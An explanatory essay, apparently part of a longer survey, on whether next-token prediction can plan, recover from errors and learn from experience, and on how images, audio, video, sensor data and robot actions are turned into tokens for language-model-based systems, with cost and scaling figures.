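If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer would contain an error 87% of the time. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to recover. People often recover from mistakes as they write, and a model can too, by detecting the mistake or running a program that finds it.

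Being able to recover from errors makes a great difference. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of tokens and then has a 10% chance at each token of getting back. The share of tokens at which it is off track levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, however long the answer gets. The formula without recovery also fits badly with R1-Zero, whose answers became longer and more accurate during the same training. If a 5,000-token answer is right 78% of the time, the model can make an uncorrected error only about once every 20,000 tokens.

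*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also replies that if errors compounded uniformly, taking a vote among many answers wouldn't help. This is less convincing, because the right answer can win the vote even if every wrong one came from compounding errors. For example, if 30% of the answers agree because they are right and the other 70% are wrong in many different ways, the right answer gets the most votes.

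LeCun's concern still applies when a model can't tell that it has made a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after an error, the model predicts every later token from text unlike its training data. A checker can catch the error in a proof or a program, but there may be nothing to check an essay or a long conversation against. In a Turing test, a model that contradicts itself can't delete what the interrogator has already read.

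### Can a text predictor plan?

LeCun also says that language models can't plan their answers. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) asked whether next-token training might prevent a model from learning to plan in the first place. They think this is the real difficulty, rather than compounding errors. An error while writing may only mean that the model has failed to carry out a good plan, and a program that checks its steps and backtracks could fix that.

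They tested this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The model gets the starting point, the goal and a jumbled list of the connections, and has to write out the right path. The only difficult decision is which path to take, and the model can make it by tracing back from the goal.

During training, however, the model is always given the correct path so far. When it has to predict the fourth point, it can look up the third in the list of connections and copy the point next to it. It can do this for nearly every token without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the first step out from the centre requires planning, and because the model can predict the rest by cheating, it gets very little help in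 learning to choose that step. Both types of network they tested failed on new puzzles of the same kind as those used in training.

This is a serious problem for next-token training, but other training goals can avoid it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success when they hid the earlier part of the answer and made the network predict several tokens at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) observes that this did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model solved the puzzle reliably when it learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on either side.

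A model can also solve the puzzle by writing out its reasoning first. It can trace the path backwards from the goal, which needs only one lookup at each step, and then write the answer forwards. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes the cheat, because the model has to build on its own earlier tokens and gets a reward only if the whole path is right. So the puzzle shows a weakness of the text-prediction stage that later training can repair if the model occasionally succeeds.

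LeCun had not changed his mind by April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data and use it to plan. The physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind took the other side in a debate covered by The Decoder. He compared prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving more offspring has produced very complex creatures. He also pointed out that language models can solve olympiad problems that were not in their training text.

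### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a different criticism in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can't take a machine far beyond what people know, and that developers are running out of good human text. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. Sutton goes further and doubts that language models are a useful starting point, because they learn to predict what a person would say instead of what will happen.

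Go is the best evidence for this view. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and beat AlphaGo. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human activities have neither. Silver and Sutton's example from mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people before producing 100 million of its own.

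Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is already a limited form of learning from experience, since the model tries something and receives feedback on whether it worked. Its main difficulty, as with Silver and Sutton's proposal, is finding a reward that can't be gamed. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, but they found no dependable reward for tasks such as writing. Passing for human is similarly hard to check, because only people can judge it.

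A system that learned from experience alone would also have to learn English. It could do this by talking to people, as children do, but it would need an enormous number of conversations before it could take a Turing test. Existing text is a much easier source of English. Experience therefore seems more useful as a later stage of training than as a replacement for text, at least for this test.

### Where these systems stand in late 2026

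A text predictor can act if a program carries out the commands it writes. For example, the model might write a command to run some tests. The program would run them and add the results to the text, and the model would continue from there. Developers can reward the model when the whole task succeeds.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on such tasks by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, so these figures don't measure how long a model could manage a department or keep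 up a friendship.

Mathematics has changed even more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A model that couldn't correct its mistakes would need an error rate below about 1 in 144,000 per token to have a 50% chance of completing a proof of just 10,000 lines, at ten tokens a line. Checking the work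 and correcting errors makes much longer proofs possible.

Measured by the amount of information received, learning to predict text accounts for nearly all of this. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the verdicts together amounted to less than a megabyte. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 3 million for every verdict. But the amount of information a system receives is a poor measure of what it can do with it. AlphaGo Zero got little from outside beyond the rules of Go and worked out the rest by playing.

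The stages multiply each other's effects. Bansal and colleagues found, for instance, that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text made later reinforcement learning much more effective. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. There is therefore no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages, and it makes more sense to ask what happens without each stage. Reinforcement learning on written answers would have practically nothing to reward if the model had not first been trained on text. R1-Zero, which reached 78% on the AIME, would have stayed at about 16% without reinforcement learning.

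The stages are also becoming harder to separate. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of what the base model learned by predicting text may therefore have come from another company's post-training.

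## How images, sound, video and sensor readings are added

A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers. The network does all its calculations on these vectors, so developers can add a photograph, a voice recording or a heartbeat reading to the same sequence if they can turn it into vectors of the same length. A model that takes in or produces more than text is called multimodal. A typed Turing test requires only text, but a test by telephone or video call would require other kinds of data, and so would any job that involves looking at things.

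### An encoder and a projection

The least compute-intensive way to add pictures is to attach a second network, called an encoder, to an existing language model. A program cuts a picture of, say, 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The encoder, already trained on a large collection of images, turns each patch into a vector that reflects what the patch shows and how it relates to the other patches.

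These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model, and their numbers mean something different. A small extra network, the projection or adapter, converts them. In its simplest form it is

h = Wv + b

where v is the encoder's vector, W and b are learned numbers, and h is as long as a word's vector. The 196 converted vectors go into the sequence, followed by a question such as "What is the dog holding?", and the model continues with text in the usual way.

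The projection learns from captioned pictures. If the caption reads "a dog with a frisbee" and the model gives "frisbee" a low probability, the training program adjusts W and b until the picture's vectors make that word more likely. The language model's own weights can stay fixed, so this stage is quick. Google's PaLM-E, an early model of this kind from 2023, took in readings of a robot's state as well as images.

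*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes a current version with one encoder for images and another for sound. The team locks the language model and trains the adapters, then the encoders. It then unlocks everything and continues training on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio.

This design is weakest on fine spatial detail, because the encoder discards information before the language model processes the question. A phone photo 4,032 pixels wide must shrink 18-fold to fit into 224 pixels, which reduces a printed letter 36 pixels high to an unreadable 2 pixels. Using more tokens per image preserves more detail. Google's *Media resolution* lists settings from 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for its Gemini 3 and 4 models, and recommends the highest for tasks such as operating a computer, where the model has to find small buttons.

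### Pictures as discrete tokens

A model with an adapter can answer questions about a picture but can't draw one, because it only produces probabilities for text tokens. Developers can add image output by representing pictures as tokens too. An image tokenizer turns each patch into a vector, finds the nearest vector in a fixed list called a codebook, and keeps only that entry's number. The language model learns to predict these numbers with the same cross-entropy loss it uses for words, and a decoder turns the predicted numbers back into pixels.

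*Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team, 2025), from the Beijing research institute BAAI, uses 131,072 image codes alongside 151,854 text tokens. Each code takes 17 bits and stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which originally takes 6,144 bits. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore shrinks from about 150,000 bytes to 417.

So much compression loses detail, and the decoder has to fill it in with what is typical of pictures. The loss is most visible in faces and small lettering. Emu3.5 has an optional second decoder that improves both, but it works from the same codes, so it can produce a sharp face that doesn't quite match the right person's.

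Generating images this way is also slow. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 4,096 tokens, which the model produces one at a time. The Emu3.5 Team trained the model further to predict an image's tokens in parallel, which made generation about 20 times faster.

Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026) found in *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* that errors accumulate over very long sequences of image tokens, much as LeCun expects them to in text. During training, the team randomly corrupts some of the earlier tokens but still requires the network to predict the correct next ones, so it learns to recover. ERNIE 5.0 also draws each picture in stages, starting with a coarse version and adding detail. To answer questions about pictures, it uses vectors from before the compression into tokens rather than the tokens themselves, because the team found that the tokens had lost too much information.

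### Training on everything from the start

Developers can mix all the kinds of data from the start of training instead of adding images to an existing language model. DeepMind's Gato, an early attempt from 2022, had 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, answering questions about images and stacking blocks with a robot arm, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, learned from documents in which text alternated with discrete image tokens. *Emu3* (2024) extended this to video by training one network from scratch to predict the next token, whether it represented text, an image or video.

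ERNIE 5.0 does this on a much larger scale, with about a trillion parameters, and includes sound as well as text, images and video. The ERNIE Team trained it from scratch to avoid what they call the "ability seesaw". When developers add pictures or sound to a finished language model, improving one ability often makes another worse.

A network can train on text and images together without predicting the images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version in which image patches enter as ordinary vectors between passages of text, and the training program calculates the loss only at the text tokens. The network learns whatever about an image helps it predict the nearby words. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports on models with no separate image encoder, in which a single layer converts the raw patches and the main network has to learn to interpret them. The models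 learned from 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens of mixed text and images.

This approach is expensive because developers need a great deal of every kind of data at once and can't reuse a language model they already have. If they later want to add another kind of input, they still have to fit an adapter.

Developers call models of this type "native", but they use the word loosely. The Qwen Team describe Qwen3.5-Omni as natively pretrained on all its kinds of input, although they started it from the weights of an earlier model, Qwen3.5. Whether a model began as a language model affects whether it counts as language-model-based. PaLM-E clearly counts, because its core was a language model before it took in any images. ERNIE 5.0 is a borderline case, because it learned to predict images and sound at the same time as text.

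### Text prediction with diffusion

Diffusion lets a model generate pictures without rounding them to codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then make a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Transfusion* (2024) combined diffusion with next-token prediction in a single network. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues, with LeCun among the senior authors, trained a series of such models from scratch.

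During training, a program takes the vectors z₀ of a real picture, draws random noise ε, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

The network receives the mixture and any text before it, and has to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. For example, if one of the numbers in z₀ is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, then the mixture is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Because t is 0.75 short of 1, adding 0.75 × 1.2 to −0.1 recovers the original 0.8.

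To draw a picture, the program starts from noise and takes 25 small steps, running the network again at each one. A single big step would produce a blur, because many different pictures could follow from the same noise and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. As the picture takes shape, fewer pictures remain possible and the predictions get sharper.

The total loss is the text loss plus three times the picture loss. Tong and colleagues chose the factor of three only to keep training stable. Text loss is measured in bits or nats, but the picture loss is a squared error, so Mahoney's idea of measuring everything by how well it compresses doesn't carry over directly to these models.

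Tong and colleagues also compared ways of turning pictures into vectors. Many earlier models had used one encoder for answering questions about pictures and another for drawing them. A single encoder, SigLIP 2, designed to recognise what pictures show, did better at both tasks than the encoders usually used for drawing. Using raw pixels without an encoder gave worse drawings but came fairly close on questions.

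In these experiments, the encoder processed each video frame separately, at 224 by 224 pixels and one frame per second, so the network had to infer all movement from stills a second apart. ERNIE 5.0 generates a small image in stages, predicting all the tokens of each stage at once, and a separate diffusion model enlarges it. The ERNIE Team keep diffusion out of the main network because they expect the diffusion and token-prediction losses to interfere with each other.

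### What an hour of video costs

Google publishes the number of tokens that its models use for each kind of input. Gemini 3 and 4 models take 70 tokens for a video frame by default, or 280 at high resolution, and 25 for each second of sound. The default is one frame per second, so a minute comes to

video with sound: 60 × (70 + 25) = 5,700 tokens

speech alone: 60 × 25 = 1,500 tokens

Timestamps bring the video's token count closer to the 100 per second that Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives as a rule of thumb. A transcript of the same minute would take about 175 tokens, according to an estimate on Google's price list. The list price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is $0.75 per million input tokens and doubles in January 2027. Google Cloud charges $4.00 per million for the larger Gemini 4 Argon.

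| One hour of | Tokens | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 10,500 | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Speech | 90,000 | $0.07 | $0.36 |
| Video with sound, default | 342,000 | $0.26 | $1.37 |
| Video with sound, high resolution | 1,098,000 | $0.82 | $4.39 |

These prices are low enough for most purposes. The more serious limit is the context window, the number of tokens a model can handle at once. A Gemini model with a million-token window can process about three hours of video by default, or one hour at high resolution. Video of a 16-hour waking day would need about 5.5 million tokens, so it wouldn't fit.

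Qwen3.5-Omni has a context window of 256,000 tokens. It uses 6.25 tokens for each second of sound, so ten hours of audio fit into 225,000 tokens. But the same window holds only about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second.

### What sampling and compression lose

An ordinary video has about 30 frames per second, so a model that receives one per second misses 29 out of 30. Something that lasts a fifth of a second, such as a wink, has a 20% chance of appearing in the frames the model receives. A fan that turns exactly once a second appears to stand still. Google warns that its models may miss details in videos with fast movement or quick cuts. Developers can raise the rate, but at ten frames per second a million tokens cover only 23 minutes of video.

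Each frame also loses detail. If the 70 tokens covered a 720p picture evenly, each token would stand for a square about 115 pixels wide, which could contain a whole line of small print.

Google's newer solution is to let the model choose which parts of a video to look at. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* describes models that call tools to search a video and inspect selected stretches of the pictures, sound or transcript. They can also change the frame rate and resolution. Google estimates that a one-hour lecture that would take 1.08 million tokens at high resolution might then take about 108,000. This suits a lecture because the transcript shows where each subject comes up. It is riskier for security footage, where the important event may be silent and last two seconds, leaving the model no clue where to look.

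Another approach is to process every frame but pass on fewer tokens. The encoder in *OmniEncoder* (2026) processes 25 frames per second, then shortens its output to the length an existing language model takes, equivalent to about two frames per second. The remaining tokens can still carry some information about movement, because the encoder also processed the frames in between.

Models often compress the sound in videos too. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that normally uses 25 tokens for each second of sound, but only one per second when the sound is part of a video. That is probably enough to tell that a dog barked, but it makes it harder to tell whether the bark came before or after a door slammed.

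A model also needs the time of each frame. Qwen's previous model encoded it in the position numbers that mark the order of a network's inputs. In long videos these numbers became very large and widely spaced, and the network had trouble relating distant moments. The Qwen Team now write the time in seconds as ordinary text before each piece of video. This adds a few tokens but lets the model use what it has already learned about numbers.

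### Speech

A sound recording is a single, extremely long sequence of numbers. The speech in *OmniCodec* (2026) has 24,000 samples per second. A speech codec, which does for sound what an image tokenizer does for pictures, reduces this to 12.5 or 6.25 frames per second, shortening the sequence by a factor of 1,920 or 3,840.

One code can't describe 80 milliseconds of a voice in enough detail, so codecs use several in layers, a method called residual vector quantization. Each layer encodes what the previous one left over. For example, if the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the number 7.3 is stored as 5, the nearest entry, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry is 2, which leaves 0.3 for a third codebook. Real codecs do this with vectors instead of single numbers. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each can distinguish about 10²⁴ different sounds,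 far more than any single list could hold.

In ERNIE 5.0, the first code of each frame mainly represents the words, because the ERNIE Team trained it to match the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The later codes add details such as the voice's tone and rhythm. The network predicts the codes one after another in its upper layers, so each frame takes up only one place in the sequence.

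A model doesn't need codes if it only takes in sound and never produces it. Qwen3.5-Omni's audio encoder starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. It reduces the number of columns 16-fold, giving one vector for every 160 milliseconds. English speakers often fit two or more speech sounds into that time, so one vector may have to represent more than one sound.

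In the older pipeline design for voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model answers in text and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. This design keeps the language model's full ability, as *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) notes, but the user and the machine have to take turns. The transcript also leaves out hesitation, laughter and sarcasm.

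Models that take in sound directly can avoid these problems, but they have their own. The Qwen Team found that their model gave noticeably worse answers to spoken questions than to the same questions in writing. To narrow the gap, they trained it to answer the spoken questions the way it had answered the written ones. When a model produces text and speech together, the speech needs more tokens than the text, and the ratio varies between languages. If the two get out of sync, the voice can skip words or misread numbers, so the Qwen Team limit how far the speech can run ahead of the text.

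Even these models mostly take turns. *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) calls turn-taking models half-duplex, as opposed to full-duplex models such as Moshi, which listen while they speak. A full-duplex model can stop when someone interrupts, or say "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking.

*Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) explains how a model can use next-token prediction to decide when to speak. While the user talks, the model keeps producing a token that means "keep listening". When the user finishes, it produces one that means "start speaking", followed by groups of one text token and four speech tokens. If the user interrupts, it produces a token that means "stop".

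A model generates speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it, so when a user interrupts, the model may have no record of how much of its sentence the user heard. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a design that gives the model the audio already played as an extra input. When the user and the model talk at the same time, the model first produces a token that marks the overlap, then processes a little more audio before either stopping or continuing. Without this step, it might stop talking whenever the user coughed.

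Full-duplex models tend to be less capable overall than turn-taking ones. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore converted a turn-taking model, Qwen3-Omni, to full duplex. Every 80 milliseconds, the converted model decides what to do. It took its turn correctly 99.2% of the time, with an average delay of 521 milliseconds, and handled 99.5% of interruptions. It scored 70.1 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken question answering, the best result for a full-duplex model. The turn-taking Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 93.1, but it is a newer model, so listening while speaking doesn't explain the whole difference.

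### Where the paired data come from

A network can learn a lot about pictures or sounds without labels, but to connect them with language it needs examples of both together. Tong and colleagues tested this by changing the mixture of training data. Adding video without captions made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary web text but worse at predicting a collection of less typical texts. The models needed images paired with text to become good at generating images or answering questions about them.

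Most image-caption pairs come from the web, where people have written captions for their pictures. Developers also use stock photographs, and have models write new captions when the originals are poor. The new captions are longer and can be more informative, but they read less like ordinary writing. Tong and colleagues found that the further the captions were from normal web text, the worse the model became at predicting text.

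The speech in videos is a source of text. The Emu3.5 Team collected 63 million videos, about 790 years of footage, and transcribed the speech with Whisper. They matched the words to still frames, keeping about one frame every four seconds. The Qwen Team trained their audio encoder on 40 million hours of recordings, with transcripts from their own speech recogniser. In both cases the model learns from another model's output, so if the recogniser consistently gets a name wrong, the new model will learn the mistake.

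Speech in a video often doesn't describe the picture. A cook slicing an onion seldom says "I am slicing an onion", because viewers can see it. The cook may be talking about something unrelated, such as the weather.

There is much less data for sounds other than speech and music. OmniCodec's training data included roughly 95,000 hours of speech and 60,000 of music, but only 800 hours of other sounds.

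### Wearables and unfamiliar sensors

People rarely write captions for their heart rate data, so *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) used a program to generate them. The data came from wearable devices worn by more than 103,000 people and totaled 59.7 million hours, or about 24 days per person. The program described each recording at three levels. A hypothetical caption might give the average heart rate, then describe its steady rise from 7:10, and finally identify the activity as a run.

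Zhang and colleagues then trained networks to connect the recordings with the descriptions, using methods first developed for images. In one, CLIP, the network receives a batch of recordings and their descriptions, and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. In another, CoCa, it also learns to write the description. The trained model can then label activities it wasn't specifically trained to recognize by finding the description whose vector is closest to the recording's.

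The captions can contain only what the program calculated from the readings or found in the accompanying records. If the wearer's heart was racing because of an argument, the caption will give only the heart rate. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) points out that this line of research hasn't tested whether people's own words would add something the sensors miss.

Unfamiliar sensors are harder to add. A language model can read an article about a new instrument and immediately discuss it, but there is no reason to expect an encoder for wrist data to work on data from a chest strap, let alone on the vibrations of a pump. The new device may take readings at a different rate or in different units, and the same movement can produce a different pattern when measured from a different place. Training a new encoder requires recordings with descriptions, which don't exist yet for a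 new sensor.

Developers can skip the encoder and give the model the readings as text or as a chart. This works for short recordings, but longer ones soon fill the context window. A motion sensor that measures three directions 100 times a second produces 300 numbers per second. At one token per number, an hour takes 1.08 million tokens, as much as an hour of high-resolution video. Averaging the readings over each second would cut the number of tokens a hundredfold but also hide a tremor that repeats five times a second.

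### Robot actions

Robot movements can become tokens in the same way. Suppose a joint can turn through a full circle, which a program divides into 256 steps of about 1.4 degrees each. The model moves the joint by predicting a number from 0 to 255. Rounding to the nearest step causes an error of up to 0.7 degrees. At the end of an arm 70 centimetres long, this is about 9 millimetres, which is accurate enough to pick up an apple but not to thread a needle.

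Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divides the range of the gripper's movement into 256 steps, rather than the range of each joint's angle. If one command can move the gripper by at most 10 centimetres in either direction, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the text string "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of a possible action. The network predicts this string as it would any other text, given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple". Since a robot can't carry out an ordinary sentence, the program allows only valid action tokens when the model is controlling a robot, according to *RT-2* (2023).

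Text models don't have spare tokens for movements, so developers reuse tokens they hardly need. OpenVLA, a later open model, uses the 256 rarest tokens in its vocabulary to represent the 256 steps, according to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

Timing is a bigger problem than rounding. RT-2's predecessor, RT-1, gave three commands per second. A hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres between commands, so it can't react to a slipping glass. Fifty commands per second with seven numbers each would require 350 tokens per second, which is a lot for a large network to generate. A method called FAST+ reduces the number of tokens by describing the movements as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does with pictures, and then giving common combinations a single token. But a large model may still be too slow. The bigger version of RT-2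 has 55 billion parameters, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that few research groups have the computing power to run it in real time.

Robots also have the least training data, because somebody usually has to operate a real machine to produce it. RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts at some 700 tasks, compared with 63 million videos for Emu3.5. To make up for this, RT-2's developers started from models that had already learned from text and images on the web. RT-2 could therefore draw on that earlier training to recognize an apple, and used the robot recordings to learn how to move.

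## Whether other kinds of input make the system more general

A robot model can use what it learned from the web to recognise an apple. It is less clear whether training on pictures, video or movement makes a model better at reasoning in general. In one of his best-known arguments against relying on text, LeCun compares the amount of data in text with the amount that reaches a child's brain through the eyes.

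### How much a four-year-old has seen

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records LeCun's calculation. The largest language models of the time had learned from about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. This was nearly all the good text on the public internet, and a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

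16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data as the models. LeCun has since made a weaker comparison. In the version quoted in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same amount as the child has taken in. The child's total corresponds to one byte per fibre per second instead of ten. Other estimates of the flow through the optic nerves are only 1 to 10 megabits per second.

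| Assumed flow through both optic nerves | Child's total by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1,150 terabytes | 11.5 times as much |
| 2 megabytes per second | 115 terabytes | 1.2 times as much |
| 10 megabits per second | 72 terabytes | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 megabit per second | 7 terabytes | 0.07 times as much |

The comparison can thus favour either side. LeCun has a better argument, which is that video is good to learn from because it is very redundant, and a network can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end, a network that has to predict the later frames can learn that objects still exist when they are hidden.

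The usual reply is that text contains far more useful information per byte. LeCun also calls language a highly compressed form of knowledge, as Litman (2026) notes in *The Annotated JEPA*, but he considers this a drawback because predicting text means modelling how people communicate and not how the physical world behaves. Yet the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" conveys in about 50 bytes a fact that a child would not learn from watching a kettle for five minutes, which would provide 600 megabytes of input at 2 megabytes per second.

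Children born blind are a more serious problem for the argument, because they receive almost none of the data in LeCun's calculation and still develop general intelligence. They can hear, touch things and move around, so general intelligence may still require some contact with the physical world, but it doesn't require a huge volume of visual data.

If we count only language, the comparison is reversed. Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more of it than children do. Children may manage with so little because they connect words with what they see and hear, which would support LeCun's view. Frank also suggests that children may start with some concepts or benefit from talking with people who respond to them, and more video would not give a model either advantage.

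### Mixing kinds of data in one model

If pictures teach a network something general about the world, then training on pictures and text together should improve its predictions of text. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, compared networks trained on two kinds of data with pairs of separate networks trained on the same amount of each. They call the two kinds synergistic if the mixed network has a lower loss than the separate ones average, and competing if it has a higher loss. Their formula is roughly

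mixed loss = average of the separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where C is a fixed benefit from combining the two kinds. The last two terms are the cost of making them share a network, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow. Suppose that C is 0.05 nats, and that sharing costs 0.2 nats in a network with a billion parameters and half as much with each tenfold increase in size. The mixed network would do worse than the separate ones at 10 billion parameters, break even at 100 billion and do better beyond that. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the break-even point the competition barrier. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text to test their predictions, and it did better than the separate models.

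*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which models trained on images and text improved at almost the same rate as text-only models. Their loss falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.049, against −0.048 for GPT-3. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 10.7% for the multimodal models and 10.5% for GPT-3. Adding images evidently doesn't slow progress, but the two losses are averages over different data, so we can't tell from them whether images made the models better at text.

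Many experiments also change two things at once. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this research, including Shukor's 457 models, and points out that several of the studies added plain text to a collection of captioned images. This lowers the share of captioned images and increases the total amount of data, and either change could explain an improvement. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes a better design, with separate runs for each kind of data, for each pair and for three kinds together. Its formula has a separate term for each direction of influence, so it can detect images helping with text even if text doesn't help with images.

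Direct evidence on whether other kinds of input improve a model's text-only ability is limited. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, adding video had mixed effects on text prediction. DeepSeek-R1 became strong at mathematics by learning from text alone. Large models can apparently take in pictures and sound without losing much of their skill with text, but there is little sign that this improves their reasoning in words.

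### Do text and image models end up alike?

Pictures would add less to a language model if it had already learned much the same things from text. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, whatever kind of data they learned from, because all the data reflects the same world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of perfect forms behind the things we see.

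To test whether vision and language models represent things similarly, researchers run pictures through a vision model and their captions through a language model. The two models' vectors can differ in length and meaning, so the researchers compare which items each model places close together. Suppose the vision model places a picture of a harbour nearest to pictures of a beach, a ferry and a lighthouse. If the language model places the harbour's caption nearest to those of the ferry, the lighthouse and a railway station, the models agree on two of the three neighbours. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that Huh and colleagues found closer agreement between more capable language models and larger vision models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from separate data.

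Scores of this kind are easy to misread. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another, using a different measure on which 1 means identical. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must have come from the networks' common design. A network's depth and width also affect the scores, as Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*

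Herbst and colleagues revisited the comparison between text and images after other researchers questioned whether the trend still held for newer language models. They found that it did, provided the captions were clean and informative. Some pairs of separately trained models agreed more closely than models trained to connect pictures with words. But they agreed much less than two vision models or two language models do. Part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because a caption such as "a harbour at dusk" leaves out how many boats there are and which way they face.

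*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed a model's activations and observed the effect on its output. For each word, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, was nearly enough to map a language model's directions onto a vision model's. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the activations for one part of an image in a model that describes pictures. This changed the second model's answer about which object was in that part of the image, but not its answers about other parts.

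A text-only model organises the names of objects in much the same way as a model that has learned from pictures. This suggests that a network can know something about the visible world without being trained on images. However, the method only covers things that have names, which excludes knowledge such as exactly how hard to grip a wet glass.

### Starting from video instead

LeCun's alternative to text prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program hides part of a picture or video. One encoder turns the visible part into vectors, another does the same for the hidden part, and a third network tries to predict the hidden part's vectors from the visible part's:

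loss = distance between predictor(encoder₁(visible part)) and encoder₂(hidden part)

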